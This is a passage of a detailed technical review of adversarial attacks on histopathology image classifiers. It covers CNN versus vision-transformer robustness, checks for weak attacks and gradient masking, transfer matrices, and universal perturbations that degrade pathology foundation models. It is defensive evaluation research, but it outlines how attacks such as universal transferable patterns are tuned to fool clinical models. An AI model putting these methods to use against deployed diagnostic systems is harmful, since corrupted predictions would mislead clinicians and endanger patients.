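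At the three small budgets, every attack succeeded least often on the ViT. PGD succeeded 6.5 times as often on the ResNet as on the ViT at the lowest budget (14.44% against 2.22%), 4.7 times as often at the middle one, and 3.5 times as often at the highest (50.22% against 14.44%). The ratios for FGSM, FAB and AutoAttack all lie between 3.5 and 7. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues described ViTs as "orders of magnitude more robust" in their preprint of March 2022 and again in the article's abstract. That phrase implies a ratio of at least a hundred, which is much larger than the measured ones.

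The Square attack gives the largest ratio, between 8 and 10 at the lowest budget, but that ratio is based on very few tiles. It changed the prediction for 26 tiles on the ResNet and about three on the ViT. One more success on the ViT would have lowered the ratio to about 6.5.

The ratio of the two networks' attack success rates depends heavily on the perturbation budget, because the ResNet's rate can't keep rising in proportion once the predictions for half the tiles have changed. It is steadier to compare the budgets that change the same share of each network's predictions. PGD changed 14.44% of the ResNet's predictions at ε = 0.00025 and the same share of the ViT's at ε = 0.0015, so by this measure the ViT withstood perturbations six times as large. FGSM, FAB and AutoAttack give nearly the same factor.

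The factor appears smaller, about three, when measured by AUROC. The ViT lost 0.050 at ε = 0.00075, slightly more than the 0.041 the ResNet lost at ε = 0.00025. If a factor of three to six also held for larger perturbations, the ViT would do as badly at ε = 0.0045 to 0.009 as the ResNet did at ε = 0.0015. Perturbations of that size are about one to two grey levels, large enough to survive in an image file. This is an extrapolation, since the study has no measurements in that range.

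The ViT's advantage was also much smaller against AdvDrop, which removes detail from the image. At strengths of 20, 40 and 60, the attack changed the ResNet's predictions on 68.7%, 67.6% and 55.8% of tiles, and the ViT's on 61.6%, 45.1% and 45.1%. A network that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still depend on fine texture that an attacker can remove.

### What the BiT control rules out

BiT did not share the ViT's advantage, which suggests that larger networks or more pretraining images are not enough to explain it. AutoAttack changed 56.9% of BiT's predictions at ε = 0.0015, compared with 48.7% of the ResNet's and 13.3% of the ViT's. At the three small budgets, BiT did better than the ResNet only against Square and, at two of those budgets, slightly against PGD. It also did better against AdvDrop at the first strength, but worse at the other two.

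This is fairly good evidence that a larger pretraining collection doesn't by itself protect a CNN. The control for size is weaker. According to the article's results, BiT has more parameters than the ResNet, but the model is also called ResNet50-v2 in the methods section, which suggests the smallest BiT, a network no larger than the ResNet.

Stale batch statistics are unlikely to be the main reason for the ResNet's vulnerability, because BiT models don't use batch normalisation and were still easy to attack. BiT instead computes the mean and variance from groups of features within each image, which is closer to what a ViT does. This comparison doesn't test whether augmentation or the optimiser had an effect.

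### How to recognise a weak attack

The attacks' low success rates against the ViT could mean that few harmful perturbations exist within the budget, or that the attacks failed to find them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe checks for telling these apart. They wrote for researchers testing defences, after a series of published defences had failed under better attacks, but the checks apply just as well to claims that an architecture is robust.

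Several of them follow from simple logic:

- A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so success should never fall as the budget grows.
- PGD takes many steps where FGSM takes one, so it should succeed at least as often.
- An attacker who knows the gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can, so white-box attacks should beat query attacks.
- An ensemble counts a success whenever any of its parts succeeds, so it should do at least as well as its best part.

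An attack's success rate should also approach 100% as the budget grows. At ε = 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale, the attacker can turn every tile into the same uniform grey square, so no network can do better than guessing. If an attack levels off well below 100% under a very large budget, Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that it was applied incorrectly.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack has run for enough steps by doubling the number and confirming that its success rate does not rise. For common photograph benchmarks with a budget of eight grey levels, they found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Query attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

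Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps or Square queries in their methods, but the number of PGD steps can be estimated from running times. PGD took 23 to 31 times as long as FGSM, depending on the network. If each PGD step took about as long as FGSM's single step, PGD ran for roughly 20 to 30 steps. That may be plenty for a perturbation budget below half a grey level, because the attack has little distance to cover. It is less likely to be enough for 25.5 grey levels, especially if the step size stayed the same.

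Square probably made far fewer than 100,000 queries. Making that many on the ViT in 30 seconds would allow only 0.0003 seconds per query, and a single FGSM step took 0.19 seconds. With more time, Square would probably have succeeded on more tiles, so its 3.1% on the ViT is best read as a lower limit.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a tile as robust only if every attack fails on it, because different attacks may succeed on different tiles. If two attacks each change 40 of 100 predictions, together they change 40 if they affect the same tiles and 80 if they affect entirely different ones. The combined success rate is therefore at least that of the best single attack. Based on the averages in the study's table, this minimum at ε = 0.0015 is 50.2% for the ResNet, 56.9% for BiT and 14.4% for the ViT.

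### Gradient masking

A network can defeat gradient attacks without being robust. If it is so confident about a tile that the computer stores the probability of the correct class as exactly 1 and the others as exactly 0, the loss is flat around that tile and its gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, so they leave the tile unchanged, even if a perturbation well within the budget would change the prediction.

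Preprocessing can have the same effect. If the software rounds every pixel to a whole grey level before passing the image to the network, a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can get round this by rounding as usual when computing the prediction, but treating the rounding step as if it left the pixels unchanged when computing the gradient.

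Researchers call such effects gradient masking. The harmful perturbations still exist, but gradient-based attacks fail to find them. Query attacks like Square are a useful test because they never compute a gradient. If Square causes misclassifications on tiles where PGD does not, masking is the likely explanation.

Square shows no sign of gradient masking in the ViT at the small budgets. At ε = 0.0015, it succeeded on 3.1% of the ViT's tiles, compared with 14.4% for PGD. Most of the other checks also came out well. Success on the ViT rose steadily with the budget, PGD did at least as well as FGSM, and FAB found no more weak tiles than PGD did. The exception is AutoAttack, which did slightly worse on the ViT than PGD at all three small budgets (13.3% against 14.4% at the highest), even though it includes PGD. The results at the largest budget suggest a possible reason. Because three gradient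 methods agree, a badly tuned attack is a less likely explanation for the low success rates on the ViT. The evidence is not conclusive, because Square had a limited number of queries and a weak query attack would also miss masking.

The BiT results show how a weak attack can change a robustness ranking. FGSM succeeded on slightly more BiT tiles than PGD at all three small budgets, although PGD should have the advantage. At ε = 0.0015, FAB succeeded on 254 BiT tiles and PGD on only 205. With PGD alone, BiT would have looked slightly more robust than the ResNet at that budget, but under AutoAttack it was clearly less robust.

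AdvDrop also fails a check, because its success rate on both the ResNet and the ViT was lower at strength 60 than at strength 20. A stronger attack should succeed at least as often, so either the scale does not measure strength as expected or the attack was not working properly at the higher settings. The results are a reason to test the ViT against other kinds of attack, but the exact success rates are not very reliable.

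Passing such checks still doesn't prove that a network is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a more determined evaluation of thirteen defences. The attackers first studied each defence for possible weaknesses. They then usually built a new loss function that gradient descent could follow more easily, tried it, and revised it after each failure. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used general-purpose attacks and did not adapt any of them to the ViT.

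### The odd results at 25.5 grey levels

At the largest budget in the study, ε = 0.1 (25.5 grey levels), the results fail two of the checks. PGD changed only 64.00% of the ResNet's predictions and 60.89% of the ViT's. It should have changed nearly all of them, since four grey levels had been enough to reduce undefended networks of both kinds to zero accuracy on photographs. AutoAttack again did worse than PGD, by a wider margin than before. It succeeded on 54.89% of the ResNet's tiles, fewer than even the single-step FGSM, which succeeded on 64.22%.

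Weak attacks could explain this, but so could the way the study counted successes. AutoAttack and Square have identical success rates on each network: 54.89% on the ResNet, 58.00% on BiT and 55.78% on the ViT. These matches would be unlikely if the attacks had failed on the remaining tiles.

The matching success rates of Square and AutoAttack make sense if both attacks had reached a ceiling. Widely used implementations of Square, FAB and AutoAttack skip any image that the network already misclassifies, but the study gives success as a share of all 450 tiles. If Square and AutoAttack made the ResNet misclassify every tile it had classified correctly, and skipped the rest, their success rate would equal the ResNet's ordinary accuracy on single tiles, which would be 247 out of 450, or 54.89%.

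An accuracy of 55% on single tiles is plausible for a three-way choice in which some tiles show only healthy tissue, and averaging over 100 tiles can still give a good prediction for the slide. The ceiling would also explain why PGD and FGSM went higher. They perturb every tile, including the misclassified ones, and sometimes move a tile from one wrong subtype to the other, which the study would count as a changed prediction. In the same row for the adversarially trained versions of the three networks, PGD again outperforms AutoAttack on all three, while Square and FAB never do. The same difference in counting could account for AutoAttack's small shortfall on the ViT at the lower budgets.

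This explanation is an inference, because the article does not report how many of the 450 tiles each network classified correctly before the attack. Such strong noise may instead have made the predictions essentially random. A random choice among three subtypes would differ from the original prediction two-thirds of the time, close to PGD's 61% to 64%.

AutoAttack's running times also seem too short. It took 6.7 seconds per tile on the ViT, while Square, which it includes, took 30 seconds alone. AutoAttack can stop early when PGD breaks a tile, but at the small budgets most of the ViT's tiles resisted PGD and should have gone on to Square. The team may therefore have used a much shorter version of Square in AutoAttack, or timed AutoAttack on tiles that broke early.

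If the ceiling is real, the success rates at small budgets need a different denominator, so the next table divides AutoAttack's successes by the number of tiles each network would have classified correctly.

| Network | Tiles correct before attack (inferred) | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 247 | 25% | 60% | 89% |
| BiT | 261 | 34% | 77% | 98% |
| ViT | 251 | 4% | 12% | 24% |

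All the networks look more vulnerable by this measure, and the ViT loses about a quarter of its correctly classified tiles at a perturbation of less than half a grey level. The ratios between the ResNet and the ViT are nearly the same as under the previous measure, ranging from about 7 down to 3.7.

The odd results therefore don't undermine the ViT's lead at small budgets. They also don't point to gradient masking in the ViT, because they appear in all three networks and Square did no better than PGD. But they do make it unsafe to conclude that more than a third of tiles can withstand a perturbation of 25.5 grey levels. Whichever explanation is right, the ViT's lead had nearly disappeared at that budget. It led by 3 percentage points against PGD and did slightly worse than the ResNet against AutoAttack and FAB.

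Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give little weight to that row. They argue that ε = 0.1 (25.5 grey levels) lies at the threshold of human perception, so someone might notice the attack, whereas perturbations well below the threshold are very hard to detect and still do serious damage to CNNs. They also point out that earlier work used ε = 0.0015. This is a good reason to test below 25.5 grey levels, but it applies equally to one, two or four grey levels, which they did not test. Later work on histology has moved into that range. For example, *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) evaluates a training method using white-box attacks with budgets of four and eight grey levels.

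### Other tests on tissue and medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking, with transformers more vulnerable than CNNs. It compared four CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) with three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin) on four medical image collections, including PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images. The seven attacks included FGSM, PGD and several variants of PGD, with budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. White-box attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in every collection. On the CNNs, the average success rate ranged from 79.6% for chest X-rays to 99.5% for skin images.

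These figures are weak evidence about robustness, because the networks had never learned the tasks. Curl and colleagues used models pretrained on photographs, without further training on medical images. They counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image afterwards. A network that has never learned to recognise nine kinds of tissue will misclassify most images even without an attack, and those errors were counted as successes.

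The effect of the budget supports this reading. As the budget grew from 2 to 32 grey levels, white-box success stayed between 99.5% and 100% for the transformers and between 93.1% and 94.1% for the CNNs. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success and perturbation size measure different things. But because success was already this high at the smallest budget, interpreting it requires the success rate at a budget of zero. Under their definition, that rate is the ordinary error rate, and if it were also above 90%, the attacks would have contributed almost nothing.

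In an earlier study of stomach tissue, the damage depended heavily on the choice of attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *GasHis-Transformer*, built a hybrid network in which one branch adds self-attention to a ResNet-50 and the other is a modified Inception-v3, a CNN. It told normal from abnormal images with 98% accuracy. They then attacked it with nine values of ε from 0.001 to 0.256. PGD and another iterative attack, DeepFool, seriously degraded it at every value. FGM, a single-step attack, had almost no effect at any value, and the damage from FGSM stopped growing above ε = 0.032.

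Chen and colleagues conclude that the network is more robust to the single-step attacks. A simpler explanation is that those attacks were too weak. FGM usually limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. If it did so here, the largest ε, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 RGB image, would change each value by only about 0.17 of a grey level. PGD's success shows that harmful perturbations could be found. Chen and colleagues compared their network with a plain ViT and several CNNs on unattacked images, but they attacked only their own, so their results don't show which of the two architectures is more robust.

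Outside histology, *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) compared a ViT with ResNet-50 and VGG16 on photographs of skin disease. The ViT's accuracy dropped sharply under PGD, and the article warns against using unprotected transformers in healthcare. The study used only PGD, and skin photographs differ from images of stained tissue in colour, texture and scale. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that self-attention protects a network on every task.

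Transformers also differ widely from one another in robustness. *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark of encoders on histology tiles, includes adversarial attacks at ε = 0.0015, the highest of the three small budgets of 2022, and at ε = 0.035 (8.9 grey levels). One summary table covers twelve pathology foundation models, all ViTs. Under the same attack, Virchow2 lost 33.2 points of classification performance on average and H-optimus-1 lost 58.4. All twelve models lost more on two-class tasks than on tasks with more classes. Virchow2, for example, lost 44.1 points on two-class tasks and 25.3 on the others. A laboratory that chooses a ViT for its robustness would still need to test its chosen encoder under attack on its own task.

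## Measuring how perturbations transfer between architectures

A hospital can block white-box and query attacks by keeping its model's parameters private and limiting access to its scores, but a transfer attack needs only a surrogate model. A network's robustness to perturbations computed from its own gradients is a poor predictor of its robustness to transferred ones. A ViT that withstands perturbations computed on itself may still fail on those computed on a CNN, particularly if gradient masking made the direct attack ineffective.

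In their 2022 comparison, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did not measure transfer between architectures. They describe ViTs as more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, but the black-box attack in the article's main text, Square, queries the target directly, and none of the six attacks moves a perturbation from one network to another. They attacked the same 450 kidney tiles on the ResNet, BiT and the ViT, so they could have measured transfer by running each network's perturbed tiles through the other two.

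### Filling in a transfer matrix

To measure transfer, a researcher trains several networks on the same task and records each one's error rate on unaltered tiles. The researcher then uses each network to compute perturbations for the same set of test tiles, with the same budget, and every network classifies every perturbed set. The results form a matrix with one row per surrogate (the network used to compute the perturbations) and one column per target (the network that classifies the perturbed tiles). The diagonal cells, where the surrogate and target are the same network, hold white-box rates, and the other cells hold transfer rates.

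An outside attacker would deliver the perturbed tiles as image files, so the researcher should round them to whole grey levels before testing the target models. Rounding erases perturbations as small as the 2022 study's three main budgets, so at those budgets every cell of the transfer table would hold only the target model's ordinary error rate.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They suppose that one CNN and one ViT each classify 100 tiles.

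| Perturbation added to the tiles | Tiles the CNN misclassifies | Tiles the ViT misclassifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Random noise within the same budget | 19 | 22 |
| Computed on the CNN | 91 | 32 |
| Computed on the ViT | 28 | 52 |

The CNN looks easier to fool than the ViT once clean errors are removed, although the raw counts make the ViT look slightly easier to fool. Of 100 tiles, the ViT misclassified 32 under the CNN's perturbations, and the CNN misclassified 28 under the ViT's. But the ViT had misclassified 20 tiles before anyone altered them, and the CNN only 10. If those tiles stay misclassified under attack, the CNN's perturbations caused errors on 12 of the 80 tiles that the ViT had classified correctly (15%), while the ViT's perturbations caused errors on 18 of the CNN's 90 (20%).

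Random noise alone caused the CNN to misclassify 9 of its 90 tiles (10%) and the ViT 2 of its 80 (2.5%). Half of the apparent transfer to the CNN could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to noise. Subtracting these noise rates leaves 10 percentage points of transfer for the CNN and 12.5 for the ViT, which reverses the order again.

The comparison is also uncertain because the two attacks were not equally strong, as the diagonal shows. Perturbations computed on the CNN broke 81 of its own 90 tiles (90%), but those computed on the ViT broke only 32 of its own 80 (40%). The ViT may be hard to attack, or the attack may have stopped after too few steps. If it stopped too early, a longer attack might also break more of the CNN's tiles, and the order could change again.

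One network per family is too few to show whether architecture affects transfer. If few perturbations transfer from a CNN to a ViT, the cause may be the difference between the families, or differences that would exist between any two networks. A useful transfer matrix includes several CNNs and several ViTs, with separately trained copies of each, so that transfer across families can be compared with transfer within them.

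### Photographs: low transfer, then better attacks

The expectation that perturbations transfer poorly between CNNs and transformers comes from work on photographs. In 2021 Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk reported in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* that perturbations computed on CNNs seldom fool transformers, and vice versa. They saw this as a possible defence, because an attacker without access to the networks would struggle to fool both a CNN and a transformer with the same image.

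The same year, Naseer and colleagues argued in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* that perturbations transferred poorly largely because of the attacks used to generate them. A standard attack on a ViT uses only the class scores after the last layer. Naseer and colleagues attached a classifier to the class token after every layer and attacked all of these classifiers together, which produced perturbations that transferred better.

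In *AMGAA*, Ou, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer from a ViT to other networks. They computed perturbations on ViT-B/16 with a budget of 16 grey levels. The attacks were targeted, so each succeeded only if the network chose one particular wrong class. The team used 20 target classes, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each. The table gives the percentage of all 200,000 attacks that succeeded.

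| Network under attack | Type | PGD | AMGAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the surrogate) | transformer | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 29.6 | 55.4 |
| RVT | transformer | 12.4 | 40.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 11.4 | 30.1 |
| VGG-19 | CNN | 9.9 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 5.6 | 14.1 |

Clean errors hardly affect these rates. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an ordinary mistake would rarely land on the chosen one.

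PGD nearly always succeeded on the surrogate and mostly failed on the other models, but the drop in success did not consistently separate transformers from CNNs. RVT, a transformer designed for robustness, resisted PGD almost as well as DenseNet-121 did. Another attack in the study, C&W, succeeded more often on DenseNet-121 (13.7%) than on RVT (9.1%). A drop in success from a ViT to a CNN is therefore weak evidence that architectural differences limit transfer, unless the attack succeeds clearly more often on other transformers than on the CNN.

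AMGAA, the team's own attack, trains a generator network to produce the perturbation and concentrates the change on the 16 of the photograph's 196 patches that carry the most weight in the surrogate's self-attention. Its success rate was slightly lower than PGD's on the surrogate but roughly two to three times as high on every other network. A low transfer rate from PGD is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

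The averages in the article include the surrogate, which makes transfer look more successful than it was. Leaving it out lowers AMGAA's average from 43.2% to 33.6% and PGD's from 27.5% to 13.8%. Since every perturbation came from a ViT, these results also do not measure how easily a CNN's perturbations would fool a transformer.

### Two CNNs and a lymph-node collection

*Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021) measured how well perturbations transfer between two CNNs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Its histology data came from PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 327,680 tiles from lymph-node slides. The networks had to detect metastatic tumour in the centre of each tile. The study includes no transformer, but it shows how much transfer to expect between two CNNs.

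The team split the training and validation tiles into two halves of 147,456, with no patient in both. The targets in the main experiments trained on the first half. Some surrogates trained on the same half, some on all of the second half, and some on only 50% of the second half.

They computed perturbations with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD. The budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 2.55 grey levels. They chose the largest budget at which the changes still looked subtle to them in every type of image they studied. They report AUROC instead of success rates, so lower numbers mean more transfer. The next table covers networks that started from random weights, whose AUROC before the attack was 0.87.

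| Surrogate's architecture | Same training half | Other half | Half of the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Different from the target's | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The target's AUROC of 0.41, which is below chance, is also a transfer result. The perturbations came from a separate surrogate network with the same architecture and training tiles as the target but a different random initialization.

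Swapping one CNN for the other reduced the drop in AUROC from 0.46 to 0.16. Keeping the architecture but training on different patients from the same collection reduced it to 0.20. Perturbations can therefore transfer quite poorly between two CNNs. If a future study found that a CNN's perturbations lowered a ViT's AUROC by 0.16, self-attention would not be needed to explain why the drop was so small.

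When the architectures differed, also changing the training tiles had little effect on transfer. Each number in the table averages two attacks and two target networks, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude from their experiments on eye photographs and chest X-rays that pretraining on ImageNet can greatly increase transfer. In their main histology experiment, however, attacks transferred better when both networks started from random weights. When the networks had the same architecture, the AUROC under attack was 0.41 with random weights and 0.61 with ImageNet weights. With different architectures, it was 0.71 and 0.75.

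They suggest that pretraining makes networks alike when the networks keep much of what they learned from photographs. In this experiment, pretraining did not raise accuracy on tissue, so the networks may have kept little. This could explain why transfer did not rise, but not why it fell. The result also does not settle how pretraining on slides affects transfer. Laboratories often use slide-pretrained encoders without changing their weights, so these encoders keep much of what they learned.

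Attacks had almost no effect across networks when the target had little training data. In one experiment, the targets were trained on about a tenth of the first half of the data and the surrogates on all of the second half. Attacks between randomly initialised networks lowered the target's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.78 when the architectures matched and to 0.79 when they differed. Between pretrained networks, the drop was slightly larger, from 0.79 to 0.73 and 0.75 respectively. Pretraining therefore increased transfer in this experiment, whereas it reduced transfer in the main histology experiment.

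As a noise control, the team also moved each perturbation's values to random positions, which preserved the size of every change but destroyed the arrangement. With these shuffled perturbations, the AUROC on histology tiles stayed at 0.87 at every budget from 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels. The intact perturbations lowered it to 0.70 (FGSM) and 0.73 (PGD) at the smallest budget and to 0.33 and 0.36 at the largest.

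### A matrix without its cross-family half

Curl and colleagues tested four CNNs and three transformers, and one of their four image collections, PathMNIST, contains histology images. They applied each perturbation only within the family it came from, so the study covers 16 surrogate-target pairs among the CNNs and nine among the transformers, but none of the 24 pairs that cross between families.

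On average across the four collections, perturbations generated on one transformer caused another to misclassify between 91.1% and 93.4% of all images. Between CNNs, the range was about 72% to 82%. Curl and colleagues infer that transformers share their weaknesses more uniformly than CNNs do. However, their networks were not trained on the medical tasks, so they may have misclassified many of these images even without the perturbations.

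The error rates barely changed with the surrogate, which strengthens that suspicion. Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4% of the images whichever CNN supplied the perturbation, and ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5%. Errors that the networks already make on clean images would produce this pattern, because they do not depend on the surrogate. Transfer rates usually vary with the surrogate, as the gap between 0.41 and 0.71 on the lymph-node tiles illustrates.

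The choice of attack also made little difference. Six of the seven attacks had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. The seventh, an ensemble attack, reached 92.3%, which Curl and colleagues present as evidence that combining surrogates helps an attacker. But they describe the ensemble as pooling the gradients of all the surrogate models in a family, and those models were also the targets. If the pool included the target, the attack had white-box access to it, so the 92.3% is not a transfer rate.

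### One pattern for seven foundation models

In a 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues tested transfer on the encoders that pathology laboratories now use. They computed a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for all tiles, and tried it on seven foundation models, all ViTs: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. The published version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds more tissue collections and two CNNs as targets.

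They built the pattern from 900 tiles of colon tissue, 100 from each of nine tissue classes. The perturbation budget was 20 grey levels, and the computation took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on the features of unaltered tiles and then kept that classifier fixed. The test set had 7,180 tiles from 50 other patients.

The attack ignores the classifier and tries to turn the encoder's feature vector in a new direction:

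$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_n)\cdot f(x_n+\delta)}{\lVert f(x_n)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_n+\delta)\rVert}.$$

Here f is the encoder, x_n is one of the N tiles and δ is the pattern, whose values δ_i may not exceed the budget. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if the original vector is (3, 4), then (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 and (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Changing only a vector's length doesn't affect the similarity, so the attacker's pattern has to change its direction.

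When the pattern came from UNI2-h, the preprint gives these accuracies for colon tiles:

| Encoder | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with the UNI2-h pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the surrogate) | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

With nine equally common classes, guessing would give about 11%, so the classifier on UNI2-h did hardly better than chance. Plots of the features suggest that this happened because the tissue classes, which formed separate groups before the attack, collapsed into one tight cluster that a linear classifier could no longer divide. The other encoders in the table were less affected but would still be useless for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the seven encoders as the surrogate and found some transfer in every pair.

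The pattern also has to work on tiles the attacker has never seen. Perturbations tailored to individual tiles reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on those tiles from 97.37% to 0%, but when the team added them to new tiles, accuracy was still 95.00%. The universal pattern was slightly less effective on the tiles used to create it, reducing accuracy to 14.10%, but it worked almost equally well on new tiles, where accuracy was 12.27%.

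As a control, the team added random noise, with each value drawn uniformly from −20 to 20 grey levels. All seven encoders kept nearly all of their accuracy, so not every perturbation within the budget causes large losses. However, the noise was weaker than the optimised pattern, with a typical size of about 11.5 grey levels, whereas many of the pattern's values sit at the limit of 20. Shuffling the pattern's own values, as Bortsova and colleagues did with theirs, would have matched the sizes exactly. Less than doubling the noise seems unlikely to make accuracy fall from 97% to 12%, though the difference in size might explain part of the smaller losses.

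### Why a weaker attack on the surrogate can transfer better

Wang and colleagues also tried the usual objective, which raises the classifier's loss. It did less damage overall and transferred noticeably worse, probably because a loss-based attack only has to push tiles across the decision boundaries of one classifier on one encoder. Another encoder arranges its features differently, and its classifier has different boundaries. A perturbation that scrambles the features themselves depends less on where those boundaries lie.

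A perturbation can change a transformer's features by altering the content of individual patches or the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Attention weights differ between networks, so a perturbation that relies on them may work very well on the surrogate but poorly on other networks.

The team therefore suppressed attention while computing the gradients, a step they call attention dropping. This pushed the pattern towards disrupting the local content of patches. They also used random masking, which hides random regions during the computation.

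Without either step, the pattern did more damage to the surrogate and less to the other encoders. Leaving out random masking alone gave the worst transfer, and leaving out attention dropping alone also reduced it. Both steps resemble regularisation, which accepts a worse fit to the training data (here, the surrogate) in return for better results on new data (the other encoders).

Step size had a similar effect. The attack ran through the 900 tiles ten times in batches of five, for a total of 1,800 steps. At the chosen setting, each step could move a pixel value by about 0.11 grey levels, so the total path could reach about 200 grey levels, ten times the budget. Larger steps kept increasing the damage to UNI2-h, but the damage to the other encoders peaked at this setting and then declined. A low white-box rate on the diagonal is a reason to check the attack, but maximizing that rate can reduce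 transfer.

Using several surrogates involved the same trade-off. When the team switched at random among a pool of encoders every eight steps, a larger pool made transfer to encoders outside the pool broader and more even, but reduced the damage to each encoder inside it.

Wang and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that independently trained encoders have learned to represent tissue in similar ways. But the seven encoders are less independent than this suggests, since two come from the company Paige and three from Bioptimus, whose H0-mini is a small model trained to imitate H-optimus-0. The study also treats 14-pixel patches as the standard design, and the perturbation pattern often contains a visible grid that lines up with the patch edges. Encoders that divide the tile in the same places may fail together for that reason, regardless of how they represent tissue.

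Some encoders outside the original seven were more resistant. CONCH, which was trained on pathology images paired with text, fell from 95.6% to 78.9% when Wang and colleagues added the pattern, a much smaller loss than Virchow2's.

### New tissue and convolutional targets

The team next applied the colon pattern, unchanged, to six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The preprint reports a loss of about 20% in accuracy across all the encoders, while the published version reports losses from 16.1% to 51.6%, depending on the encoder. Both sets of results show that the pattern works on tissue that was not used to design it. The published version adds four further collections, on which accuracy fell as low as about 22% and 14%.

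These tests used the full 20 grey levels, and the changes may sometimes be visible. Wang and colleagues describe the attacked colon tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but in the published version they mention "clear visual perturbations" for the tumour tiles. Smaller budgets reduced the damage to every encoder, so an attacker limited to one to four grey levels would achieve less than these figures suggest.

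The published version then tests the ViT-generated pattern on two CNNs built for pathology, KimiaNet and CSCO. This is direct evidence of transfer between ViTs and CNNs on stained tissue.

| CNN | Tissue | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with the ViT-made pattern | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KimiaNet | six tumour types | 87.21% | 57.51% | 29.7 |
| CSCO | six tumour types | 51.03% | 11.59% | 39.4 |
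| KimiaNet | lung and colon (LC25000) | 92.75% | 46.89% | 45.9 |
| CSCO | lung and colon (LC25000) | 83.14% | 20.01% | 63.1 |

On the six tumour types, the two CNNs lost 29.7 and 39.4 points. Both losses fall within the published range for the transformers, 16.1% to 51.6%, if that range is also in percentage points. A pattern designed to exploit transformers therefore harmed these two CNNs about as much as it harmed other transformers, which is hard to reconcile with a strong barrier to transfer between the two families. The patch grid also cannot fully explain the transfer, because a CNN does not cut its input into patches.

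Wang and colleagues conclude that the pattern disrupts features regardless of architecture. That may be right, but the preprint's noise control covered only the seven transformers. CNNs might be more sensitive to any disturbance of 20 grey levels, in which case some of their performance loss would not be adversarial. CSCO was also already poor at classifying the tumour types, so a small perturbation may have been enough to change its predictions.

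These results also do not contradict the ViT's advantage in the 2022 study, because Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked the models directly and used perturbation budgets more than 50 times smaller.

The seven-encoder matrix shows that perturbations transfer readily among transformers, and the CNN tests show that they also transfer from transformers to CNNs. These results are not enough to rank the two architectures, because a ranking also requires perturbations computed on CNNs. A researcher could compute a perturbation on KimiaNet with the same objective, test it on the seven transformers and on other CNNs, and repeat the whole matrix at one, two and four grey levels. If the transformers lost much less performance than the CNNs, after accounting for clean errors and noise, a hospital concerned about attackers without access to its model would have a reason to prefer transformers.

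## Explaining why the two architectures respond differently

On the kidney tiles, the ViT withstood perturbations three to six times as large as the ResNet did. To find out why, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the two networks' gradients, adversarial noise patterns, feature vectors, and maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They found differences in all four. But a robust network will differ from a fragile one in many internal measurements because it is robust, so a difference explains the robustness only if changing it would also change the robustness.

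### Smaller gradients

The ViT's gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's. Within a small budget ε, the most that a perturbation can raise the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where the sum runs over all pixel values. If one network's gradients are a quarter the size of another's, the attacker needs four times the budget to raise its loss by the same amount.

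This approximation is probably accurate for perturbations below half a grey level, because FGSM's single step did almost as much damage there as PGD's many steps. If so, the gradient and the attack success rate measure nearly the same thing, so the network with fewer successful attacks should also have smaller gradients. The finding does not explain why those gradients are small.

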